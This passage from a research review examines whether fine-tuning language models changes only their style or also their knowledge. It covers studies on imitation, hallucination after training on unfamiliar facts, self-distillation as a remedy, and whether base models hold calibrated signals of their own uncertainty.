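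These results show that a thousand examples can produce a likeable assistant. They are weaker evidence about knowledge, because they rest on the same kind of preference judgement that led Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers to rate inaccurate student models highly. Data selection also matters for hedging. To match the style of an assistant, Zhou and colleagues discarded Stack Exchange answers written in the first person, a filter that removes every answer that says "I think" or "I'm not sure", even when the doubt was appropriate.

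Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a fine-tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the fine-tuned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

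Across 1,000 examples with Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. The chat version had also received reward-based training, but the results were similar for two models fine-tuned only by imitation, including Vicuna. In all three comparisons, 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted. These were mostly words of style, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and were more common near the start of an answer. Words that conveyed facts mostly came at unshifted positions. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first.

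Lin and colleagues then got base models to behave like assistants without further training, by putting three sample answers and instructions in the prompt. On some strong base models, this matched or beat fine-tuning. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that base models given sample answers and rough hints about content produced replies as similar to aligned models' replies as those were to each other.

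The token counts are good evidence that fine-tuned models draw on facts from pretraining. But a change in only a few tokens can still matter to the reader, because a single word such as "probably" can determine how firm a statement is. "Probably" also belongs to the same broad class as the words that shifted most.

An unshifted token also doesn't have to reflect knowledge in the base model. In the earlier example, a bridge has ten equally plausible designers. Once the fine-tuned model has written "The designer was", the base model has to continue with a name, and the name with a slight edge will rank first even if its probability is close to 10%. Rank alone doesn't distinguish this position from one where the base model gives the top name a probability of 99%. The important shift came earlier, when the fine-tuned model began a flat statement.

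### Phrases borrowed from the training answers

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, found that many of the errors fine-tuned models make come from the answers they were trained on. If fine-tuning changed only style, the errors should come from gaps in what the base model knows. The researchers fine-tuned base models of several sizes on answers written by people and by ChatGPT, either updating all the weights or training only the few that LoRA adds.

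LoRA changed the base model's word choices mostly at the start of sentences and in words of style, much as Lin and colleagues had described. Full fine-tuning changed words of every kind throughout the answer, and the content it added was often wrong. GPT-4 graded a LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples as more factual than a fully fine-tuned model trained on 326 times as many.

Experts then marked false or unhelpful phrases in the answers of fully fine-tuned models, and about 72% of these phrases appeared in the training data. When asked what causes the northern lights, one model replied with places to see them, which it had taken from a training answer on the same topic. Another, when asked for the largest and shortest words in English, combined parts of training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

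A common phrase will turn up in a large dataset by chance, so Ghosh and colleagues also asked experts whether each phrase came from an example about a related concept. The experts found such a source for 87% of 1,000 phrases from fully fine-tuned models, but only 13.9% of 500 from LoRA models. The judgements are partly subjective, and Ghosh and colleagues admit that tracing a phrase to its source is hard. Still, chance alone would not explain such a large difference between the two methods.

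They also found that models copied the length of their demonstrators' answers. LIMA's examples include long, detailed answers from people who knew the subject. After full fine-tuning on them, a model would often begin correctly, run out of facts and invent more to reach the usual length. On subjects the model had learned well, the long answers were accurate, and the detail improved them.

Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the LIMA answers while keeping them correct, then repeated the training on the shortened answers. The new model hallucinated less and scored higher for factuality and helpfulness, but its answers had less depth. So student models seem to copy a demonstrator's level of detail much as they copy a firm tone, even on subjects where they have less knowledge.

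### How much can a few examples teach?

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) object that chat-style tests were bound to make fine-tuning look superficial. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or multi-step reasoning. Accuracy on every task kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law.

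To see what was improving, they used GPT-4o to help sort the errors on mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew, and accounted for nearly all the change in total errors.

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with the same base model trained on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the LIMA paper's instructions, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the maths version 0.24% of the time. This shows that a preference judgement can favour the less accurate model. It doesn't prove that LIMA's original ratings were wrong, since most of its test prompts had no single right answer.

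*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines "superficial" more exactly, as whatever a base model can gain by changing only its final layer, which turns internal activity into scores for tokens. Superficial knowledge was enough to make a model safe and less toxic, but it did not close the gap between the base model and the aligned one in mathematics or on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite people to repeat common misconceptions.

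Part of this dispute is about words. When a model solves more problems after seeing a thousand solutions, one side can say it has learned to reason and the other that it has learned to use an ability it already had. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both descriptions with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task *T* at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach that performance:

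$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or new weights, each of which adds to its length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but would need a very long one without it.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones that work, which gives an upper limit on the shortest length. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as 545 characters of plain text, raised the 32-billion version of Olmo 3 to 72.2% on school maths problems. No base model they tested had scored above 29.6% without help. The highest scores could require much longer programs. Before post-training (the combined fine-tuning that turns a base model into a released one), SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed a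 program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best result. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little further difference. The post-training data had included the training sets for these tests, which may account for some of the drop in program length.

On this definition, Raghavendra and colleagues' rising curves don't refute the hypothesis, because a short program can be enough for a moderate score on a task even if a very high score requires a long one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also dispute the final-layer test. Changing only that layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, so failing the test doesn't mean that the model lacked the ability.

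The 2023 claim that a little fine-tuning can bring out much of what a base model has already learned still stands. The stronger claim, that fine-tuning affects only style, does not fit the gains in mathematics or the phrases that Ghosh and colleagues traced to training answers. Under the weaker claim, a model could learn either calibrated uncertainty or only how experts hedge. If a base model already holds information about its own uncertainty, a small set of examples might be enough to teach it to express that information. But if the hedges in those examples follow someone else's uncertainty, they would not teach the model to use its own.

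### Copied reasoning

Many newer student models learn from reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its final answer. Ghosh and colleagues thought their findings might not apply to such data. A trace shows how to reach an answer, so a student could learn a method from it that works on new problems. But the student could instead learn only what working looks like.

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) put errors into solutions to school maths problems, for example by swapping division for multiplication, and carried each error through to the end. They then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on datasets in which 10% to 100% of the solutions were corrupted. In some datasets, only the working or only the final answer was wrong.

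A model trained on correct solutions solved 43.6% of the test problems, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. When every training solution was corrupted, the average fell to 13.8%. Errors should have made little difference if models learned only the layout of a solution, so they evidently learned content too, including the mistakes.

When Misra and colleagues then added reward-based training, accuracy rose to about 60% whether the earlier traces had been right or wrong. In another version, they began with only eight traces of three lines each, all containing false sums (one gave 26 as the sum of 655 and 115). After reward-based training, this model solved 69.3% of the problems, compared with 35% for a model trained without imitation. The false sums can't have taught it arithmetic, so the useful part must have been the traces' layout.

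This supports the view that models learn the form from imitation and the method from later training with rewards. However, the evidence comes from one small model and one set of problems. It also concerns what imitation must provide for later training to work, and a model that gets no later training keeps the errors it has copied.

A student model can also pick up its teacher's checking habits from reasoning traces. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counted how often models reconsidered their earlier steps, for instance by writing "wait". Before training on chemistry traces from Kimi K3, the student, Qwen3-8B, did this in every trace. Kimi K3 did it in only 10.6% of the 40,000 training traces, and after training, the student did it in 12.6% of its own. The student's rate per thousand tokens fell from 11.9 to 0.27.

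The student lost its habit of backtracking, and its traces became steadier, like its teacher's. The teacher's traces may have been steady because it was given the reaction's product in advance, or because its instructions asked for concise working under fixed headings. The experiment can't separate these causes. Backtracking is one way doubt appears in a trace, though it differs from hedging in the final answer, and in this experiment its frequency followed the training data almost exactly.

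Form and content are also hard to separate when developers write traces for a particular student model. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) distinguishes the facts and connections in a trace from how easily the student can learn from its wording. Both affect how well a trace teaches, since a correct derivation may be too compressed for a small model to learn from, and familiar wording can help the model learn a wrong step.

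These studies narrow the 2023 conclusion. Student models can learn content, correct or not, from demonstrations when the training and test problems are alike. The evidence that they also copy style is as strong for reasoning traces as it was for chat answers.

### Why a confident tone doesn't settle the question

The measure closest to stated confidence in all this work is the share of answers with an authoritative tone, which was 98% for both ChatGPT and its student. Suppose a student answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and hedges on only two. Its firm answers would be right 61% of the time if both hedges fell on wrong answers, and 59% if both fell on right ones. With so few hedges, even a perfect link between hedging and knowledge would barely affect the accuracy of the firm answers.

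A teacher model that almost always sounds sure gives the student few hedges to copy. The experiment can show that the student picks up a firm tone, but a fair test of whether it also learns to express doubt would need a teacher that often does so. Gudibande and colleagues measured tone and accuracy on different prompts, so their figures can't be combined to find how often the firm answers were wrong. GPT-4 also judged each answer as a whole, so an answer could count as authoritative even if it hedged one of its claims.

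Higher accuracy doesn't show that a student is calibrated, either. A student that goes from 20% to 27% on factual questions has become more useful, but its firm answers could still be no more reliable than its hedged ones. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) goes beyond accuracy by comparing how much reasoning a model writes on each problem with how long people take to solve it. A close match would mean that the model writes more on problems people find hard, but as in Xia and colleagues' simulation, that could happen without any link to what the model itself knows.

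To find such a link, researchers would have to record which questions the base model reliably gets right before fine-tuning. They would then have to check whether the student hedges on the others, as in the example of the minor composers.

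## Does training on unfamiliar facts make a model invent more?

Schulman argued that fine-tuning a model on answers it hasn't already learned will teach it to guess. Experiments since 2024 have found a related but different harm. A model trained until it has learned many new facts starts to miss questions it used to get right. Most of this loss looks like damage to stored facts, and developers can largely avoid it.

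Researchers use "hallucination" for both this damage and a learned habit of answering whether or not the model knows the answer. In the earlier example of two minor composers, damage to stored facts would make the model give a wrong birth year for the composer it knew. A habit of answering would make it state a year for the composer it never knew, when it might otherwise have hedged or abstained. This habit doesn't lower accuracy, because the model didn't have the right answer anyway, but it gives the reader more firm statements that are false.

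### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduced the experiment that later work builds on. The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short questions generated from Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?" The questions covered 12 kinds of fact, including birthplaces, spouses and record labels.

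Before fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model each question many times. A base model needs examples to answer in the right format, so each prompt began with four sample questions and answers of the same kind. For each of ten different sets of samples, the researchers recorded the model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable token, and 16 answers drawn at random from its probabilities. They then sorted the questions by the results.

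| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer right with all ten sets | 24% |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer right with some sets | 23% |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never right, but a random draw sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% |

The "unknown" label proved reliable. After fine-tuning on other facts, no model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

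Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions and answers, varying the share of unknown facts from none to all. Training ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, long enough for the model to reproduce every training answer. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

### What learning the new facts cost

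The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model could reproduce most of the known training answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. When half the training facts were known and half unknown, the model scored 43.0% on the test if training ended at this peak (early stopping) and 38.8% after 50 epochs.

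The researchers removed the unknown facts and trained again on the rest to find out whether those facts were harmful or merely useless. With early stopping, removing them made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained without unknown facts did better, and their advantage grew with the number of unknown facts removed. The unknown facts therefore did harm only once the model had learned them.

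The damage is easiest to see in models trained on a single category of fact.

| Trained only on | Highly known questions, early stopping | Highly known questions, 50 epochs | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known facts | 98.7% | 98.4% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known facts | 98.4% | 97.5% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known facts | 95.0% | 73.5% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
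| Unknown facts | 95.6% | 55.8% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The base model answered every highly known question correctly with all ten sets of samples. After it learned 6,142 unknown facts, it got more than 40% of these questions wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a formula to the results from every dataset and epoch:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

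Here |*D*| is the size of the dataset, and the two *N*s count the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Learning unknown facts lowered accuracy about as much as learning the same number of known facts raised it. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but it describes a correlation within these runs and may not hold for other models or datasets.

Training only on highly known facts is an imperfect remedy. In the table, the model trained on maybe known facts did better overall, mainly because it answered 69.9% of the maybe known test questions correctly with early stopping, compared with 60.1% for the model trained on highly known facts. Training on facts that a model recalls unreliably seems to help it recall others like them. Gekhman and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 followed the general advice by matching their fine-tuning examples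 to what the model had learned in pretraining.

Early stopping only helps if developers measure factual accuracy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, describes supervised models that OpenAI trained for 16 epochs. Their loss on held-out examples rose after the first epoch, but OpenAI kept training because more epochs improved human preference ratings and reward model scores. A developer who decides when to stop this way could easily train past the point where Gekhman and colleagues saw accuracy fall.

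### How new facts damage old ones

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied the same problem by training a small model (44 million parameters) from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The biographies stated the same facts in many wordings, and the researchers tested the model on each person with wordings it had not seen used for that person, so it couldn't succeed by memorising sentences.

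They compared the model's loss on these facts with that of an ideal baseline model, which assigns probabilities according to how common each attribute is, without information about any individual. If there were 100 equally common birthplaces, the baseline would give each one a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. A model that put 90% on one wrong city and spread the rest evenly would have a loss of 6.9. A loss above the baseline is therefore a sign of overconfidence.

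Early in training, the model reached the baseline and stayed there for some time. When it then began to learn facts about individuals, it also became overconfident about people outside its training data, assigning high probabilities to wrong details about them. This is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' argument, which predicts calibrated probabilities only on questions like those in the training data. The model was still less confident about new people than about those it had trained on, so its probabilities carried some information about which people it knew.

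Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on a new set of people. Within the first few hundred steps, it lost much of what it knew about the original people while learning very little about the new ones. The more new people there were, the greater the loss. With longer training, the model eventually learned the new facts. Fine-tuning on some of the original people did not cause a similar loss, so further training alone does not explain it.

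The overconfidence makes the new facts harder to learn. Training has to lower the score of the wrong city before the right one can take its place. Zucchet and colleagues found that correcting such errors takes many steps, during which the model's older knowledge deteriorates.

They trace the damage to how a language model stores facts. Attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, combine the parts of a name into one internal representation that works as a key. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, return the facts stored under that key, and a later attention layer selects the one relevant to the sentence. In this account, storing facts under new keys changes weights that also hold the old facts.

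Two findings support this explanation. The model's attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, so it was probably looking up names the same way as before. A much simpler network, with one hidden layer and no attention, also lost old associations when it learned new ones. This evidence is indirect, since Zucchet and colleagues did not locate the individual facts that the new ones had damaged.

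Mixing the original biographies into the fine-tuning set helped the model recover some of the lost facts and reduced the final loss, but it did not prevent the initial drop. Developers who fine-tune somebody else's model often don't have its pretraining data, so they may not be able to do this.

### Newer models, and learning facts without the loss

The 2024 result came from one model, PaLM 2-S. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues replicated the result with Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They trained each model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts.

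The smallest model reached 93% on the test within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed near its peak. The two larger models ended at 85% to 86%, 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on "maybe known" questions, whose answers the models recalled less reliably, dropping by 18 to 21 points across the three models. These models are small by current standards, and none reasons step by step before answering, so the size of the effect in larger or reasoning models is still uncertain.

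Kaplan and colleagues then looked for ways to avoid the loss. Their main remedy, self-distillation, starts by training the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format. They freeze a copy of the model at this point and continue training the original on all the facts with a second term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta;\theta_1)$$

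The task term is the ordinary imitation loss. The distillation term measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy θ₁, and λ sets the weight of this term. A larger λ reduces forgetting but slows the learning of new facts. The results below are for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with λ = 1.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
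|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |
| All facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All facts, changing only feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All facts, changing only attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All facts, LoRA at its best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| All facts, self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation let the model learn nearly all the new facts while losing only about two points from its peak, so learning facts by imitation doesn't inevitably cause the damage. LoRA gave much less protection than self-distillation, although a reader of Goldberg's essay had suggested it might preserve factual accuracy better than full fine-tuning.

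The table's rows for single layer types fit Zucchet and colleagues' account, since changing only the feed-forward layers reproduced the learning and the forgetting. Changing only the attention layers protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, which is useful when developers want to teach only a format. However, the table's figures conflict with an appendix in which Kaplan and colleagues write that changing the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting and that only a single part of it could safely change.

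A training set in which half the examples are unknown facts is also an extreme case, so the researchers fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, a much smaller drop than in the controlled experiment. With self-distillation, accuracy rose to 85.2% instead.

### Is it forgetting or a habit of answering?

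Gekhman and colleagues originally favoured the explanation that the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge. They tested their models on seven kinds of fact that were not in the training data and found that the harm carried over. For example, learning unknown locations could make a model worse at naming founders. The loss reached 6 points on these kinds of fact, compared with 14 on the kinds in the training data. The habit would spread in this way, but so could damage to a shared store of facts. They also acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model that gets a known question wrong has forgotten the fact or still stores it but fails to produce it.

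The 2026 experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, including Gekhman, suggest that damage caused the errors. The researchers taught a model which real country each of a set of made-up places was in. In one version, the places' names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, the names were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both versions, and none of the training answers had any basis in what it knew before. If learning to answer without knowledge had caused the errors, both versions should have done similar harm.

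Training on a million invented facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points when the facts used realistic names and by no more than 4 when they used identifiers. The researchers also made two kinds of hybrid names and measured how similar the base model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities. With 10,000 facts per kind, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the least similar names, and by 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as similarity rose. A simple shortage of storage doesn't explain this pattern either, because the number of new facts was the same each time.

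Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model of memory. Suppose the model learns answer *a* for a new subject *j*. The score of any answer *y* for an old subject *h* then changes by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}_j\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

The *k*s are the internal representations of the two subjects, and η is the learning rate. The *u*s are the directions that stand for answers, and ū<sub>j</sub> is the average of what the model predicted before the update. The last factor is the similarity between the subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two names have similar representations. After enough such updates, "Greece" scores higher than "Italy", and the model gives the wrong country. This happens more easily when the correct answer has only a small lead, which may be why "maybe known"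 facts suffered most.

This is good evidence that damage to stored facts explains the lost accuracy, but it doesn't rule out that the model also learned to guess when it doesn't know the answer. The test questions covered only facts the model had known, so that habit would not have affected the results. The model could also have learned to guess about strange identifiers without guessing more about real places. Testing for the habit would require asking about facts the model never knew and counting how often it states an answer, hedges or abstains.

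Other work comes closer to that test. Gekhman and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues, who found that when a model doesn't know the answer to a question, its reply resembles those it was shown in training for examples it didn't know. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half the answers were unknown to the model and replaced those answers with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model trained on this data answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 epochs, it answered slightly fewer, with the same accuracy. The model trained on the original answers had answered every question.

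The new labels removed the unfamiliar facts as well as the examples of answering them, so this experiment can't separate forgetting from habit. It does show that how readily the model answers depends heavily on the demonstrations. With early stopping, the extra caution also reduced the share of all test questions answered correctly, from 43% for the model that always answered to about 36% for the model that could abstain.

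### What the InstructGPT figure measured

The standard counter-evidence is still a chart in the InstructGPT paper, which shows that the supervised fine-tuned models hallucinated least. The chart combines results for models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, so it can hide differences between sizes.

A more basic problem is that human labellers recorded the chart's hallucinations only on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text in the prompt, where the answer should contain only information from the input. On these tasks, GPT-3 added unsupported information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. Goldberg's argument doesn't cover such tasks, and the chart is weak evidence about what a model does when it lacks a fact.

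*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which the model answers without any text to consult. An automatic judge marked whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The largest models scored as follows when the prompt contained only sample questions and answers.

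| 175-billion-parameter model | False | True but uninformative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base model | 71.6% | 3.3% | 25.1% |
| After imitation fine-tuning | 48.5% | 24.4% | 27.1% |
| InstructGPT, with reward-based training | 28.8% | 2.3% | 68.9% |

Part of the counter-evidence is still valid. Imitation lowered the share of false answers on questions the model had to answer from memory, so it doesn't always make a model invent more. But the supervised model gave hardly any more answers that were both true and useful than the base model did. Almost all its improvement came from replies that avoided a false claim without answering the question.

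The advantage of reward-based training depended on the prompt. When the prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the supervised model gave false answers to 14.8% of the questions, compared with 39.0% for InstructGPT. But only 20.6% of the supervised model's answers were both true and informative, so it had become even more evasive. TruthfulQA results can't establish whether it evaded the questions it didn't know the answers to, because nobody had first recorded which answers it knew.

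## Does a model have a signal of its own uncertainty before it is taught to hedge?

Fine-tuning can tie a model's hedges to what it has learned only if the model's internal state differs between answers it has learned and answers it is guessing. Base models have such a signal, and on many kinds of question the probabilities they assign to answers match how often those answers are right. But the signal gets less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question, and much of it may reflect how hard a question is for any model. Base models also rarely express this signal in words.

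In the example of the two minor composers, whether the model writes "1741" or "probably 1741" depends on its activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process the text. If these numbers did not differ between a birth year the model knows and one it guesses, no set of demonstrations could teach it to hedge more on the guess.

### Three ways to read the signal

Token probability needs the least compute of the measures, because it requires only one answer, but it is hard to use on open questions, where the same answer can be worded in many ways.

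Sample consistency avoids the problem by counting how often repeated answers agree in meaning. It requires many answers per question, and it can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's activations. They run the model on many questions, record the activations at the last token of each question, and label the question by whether the model goes on to answer it correctly. A simple probe then estimates the chance of a right answer as

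$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are the numbers the probe learns, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The language model's weights stay fixed, so the probe can use only what the activations already contain. If the probe scores well, it may have found the model's own uncertainty or just the topic and difficulty of the question. A good score also doesn't show that the model uses this information when it writes.

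### Asking a model to check its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) provided the standard early evidence in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all before fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models assigned to answers matched well with how often those answers were correct, even on TruthfulQA.

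Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was worse when the model had to write out an option instead of its letter, and when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the 52-billion-parameter model chose too rarely even after seeing five examples. Comparing four concrete options is easier than judging whether each is true, and answering an open question is closer to judging truth than to comparing options.

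Kadavath and colleagues had models answer open questions, then put a sampled answer back into the prompt and asked the model whether it was true or false. They called the probability the model gave to "True" P(True). With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

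The examples improved calibration more than AUROC. The model could already rank its answers to some extent, and the examples helped it turn that ranking into better-calibrated probabilities. This is encouraging for fine-tuning because it suggests that demonstrations don't have to create the signal. P(True) also improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt included five of the model's own sampled answers, which gave a rough indication of how consistent its answers were.

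In another experiment, the researchers trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer, or P(IK). They sampled 30 answers to each question to measure how often the model was right, then trained an extra output on the network to predict that frequency. The method resembles a probe, but they fine-tuned the whole network, not just the new output. It therefore shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, which may be more than its activations contained before fine-tuning.

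| AUROC of P(IK), 52-billion model | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths (in neither training set) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

After training on trivia alone, the model could partly distinguish questions it would get right from those it would get wrong on other tasks, but its probabilities were often far off. It gave low probabilities to nearly all story-completion questions, whether or not it could answer them. If a developer used those probabilities to decide when the model should hedge, it would hedge on nearly every story.

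P(IK) did respond to new information in the prompt. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing. When the researchers added a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, the figure rose to 78%, although the training had included no such articles. On maths problems, correct hints raised P(IK) more than wrong hints did, and hints taken from other problems lowered it.

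### The model's knowledge or the question's difficulty

A model could do well on most of these tests by learning which questions are hard in general. Kadavath and colleagues checked for this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different pretraining data. They trained each to predict its own success on trivia, then looked at test questions that only one of the two got right.

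| Average P(IK) | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was more confident on the questions that only it could answer, and difficulty shared by both models can't explain this. But the differences were only 5 to 7 points, so model A's score on one of these questions is very weak evidence of which group the question came from.

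The researchers also trained each model on the other's record of right and wrong answers. Model B predicted its own record better than model A predicted it, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85. Model A had no such advantage, since both models reached 0.86 on its record. The two models shared some pretraining data and got many of the same questions right, so models whose knowledge differs more might show a larger effect. Still, the result fits Moran and Whiting's later finding that models' reports about what they can answer mostly follow a shared ranking of difficulty.

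A high AUROC may therefore mostly reflect how difficult questions are in general, as in Xia and colleagues' simulation. A student that hedged on that basis would fail to hedge on facts that the demonstrator knows and the student doesn't.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI reported in *GPT-4*, its 2023 announcement of the model, that the base model was "highly calibrated" and that post-training had reduced this calibration.

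OpenAI's comparison of a model before and after post-training supports the claim that the signal exists before a model learns to act as an assistant. It can't show what imitation does to the signal, because it covered only the start and end of post-training. If post-training began with demonstrations and continued with rewards, as InstructGPT's did, either stage could have caused the change. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the stages separately by comparing three Mistral models, and their results suggest that the later stage caused it.

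A model can also become worse calibrated and still keep information about its uncertainty. Suppose a base model gives one answer 70% of the time, and that answer is right 70% of the time. If training with rewards then teaches it to always give its likeliest answer, its token probability rises to nearly 100% while its accuracy stays the same. Kadavath and colleagues found something like this in a reward-trained model that looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities, to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. Flattening can't change which option ranks highest, so the model must have kept much of the useful ordering.

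### Calibration over the meaning of answers

Multiple-choice tests don't show whether base models are calibrated when they have to produce the answer themselves. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this using sample consistency as the measure and found that most are. They ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, using two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. The result held whether the base models answered in a word or in a full sentence.

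Their theory applies only if a model can predict, before it starts writing, how its own answers will be distributed, though it doesn't have to know which one is correct. To test this, the researchers took Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained a small LoRA on each to predict the distribution of the model's own answers to school maths problems from the question alone. Models that learned to do this accurately also tended to be better calibrated. The theory's link between calibration and the training loss has a full proof, but its step from what a model can easily learn to what pretraining teaches it rests on weaker results and on the experiments.

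The condition fails when a model reasons before it answers, because it can't predict the result of a long calculation. Base models that reasoned through school maths problems were underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones, the model's confidence is 60%, even though the most common answer to problems like this is almost always right. If developers used these percentages to decide where to hedge, the model would express too much doubt about those answers. But instruction-tuned models that reasoned were overconfident on the harder maths set.

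The theory covers only questions like those in the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, which contains common misconceptions, as a dataset where calibration may fail. They did not test it. Kadavath and colleagues got a good result on TruthfulQA, but their models could see the correct answer among the options, so it isn't a direct counterexample.

### Surprise and humility in Classical Chinese

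If base models have this signal, they might learn to express it from ordinary text, which contains many hedges. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, using a model with no fine-tuning. They trained the 318-million-parameter model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language Chinese writers used until the early twentieth century.

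Their internal measure was perplexity, which shows how unexpected a text is to the model:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

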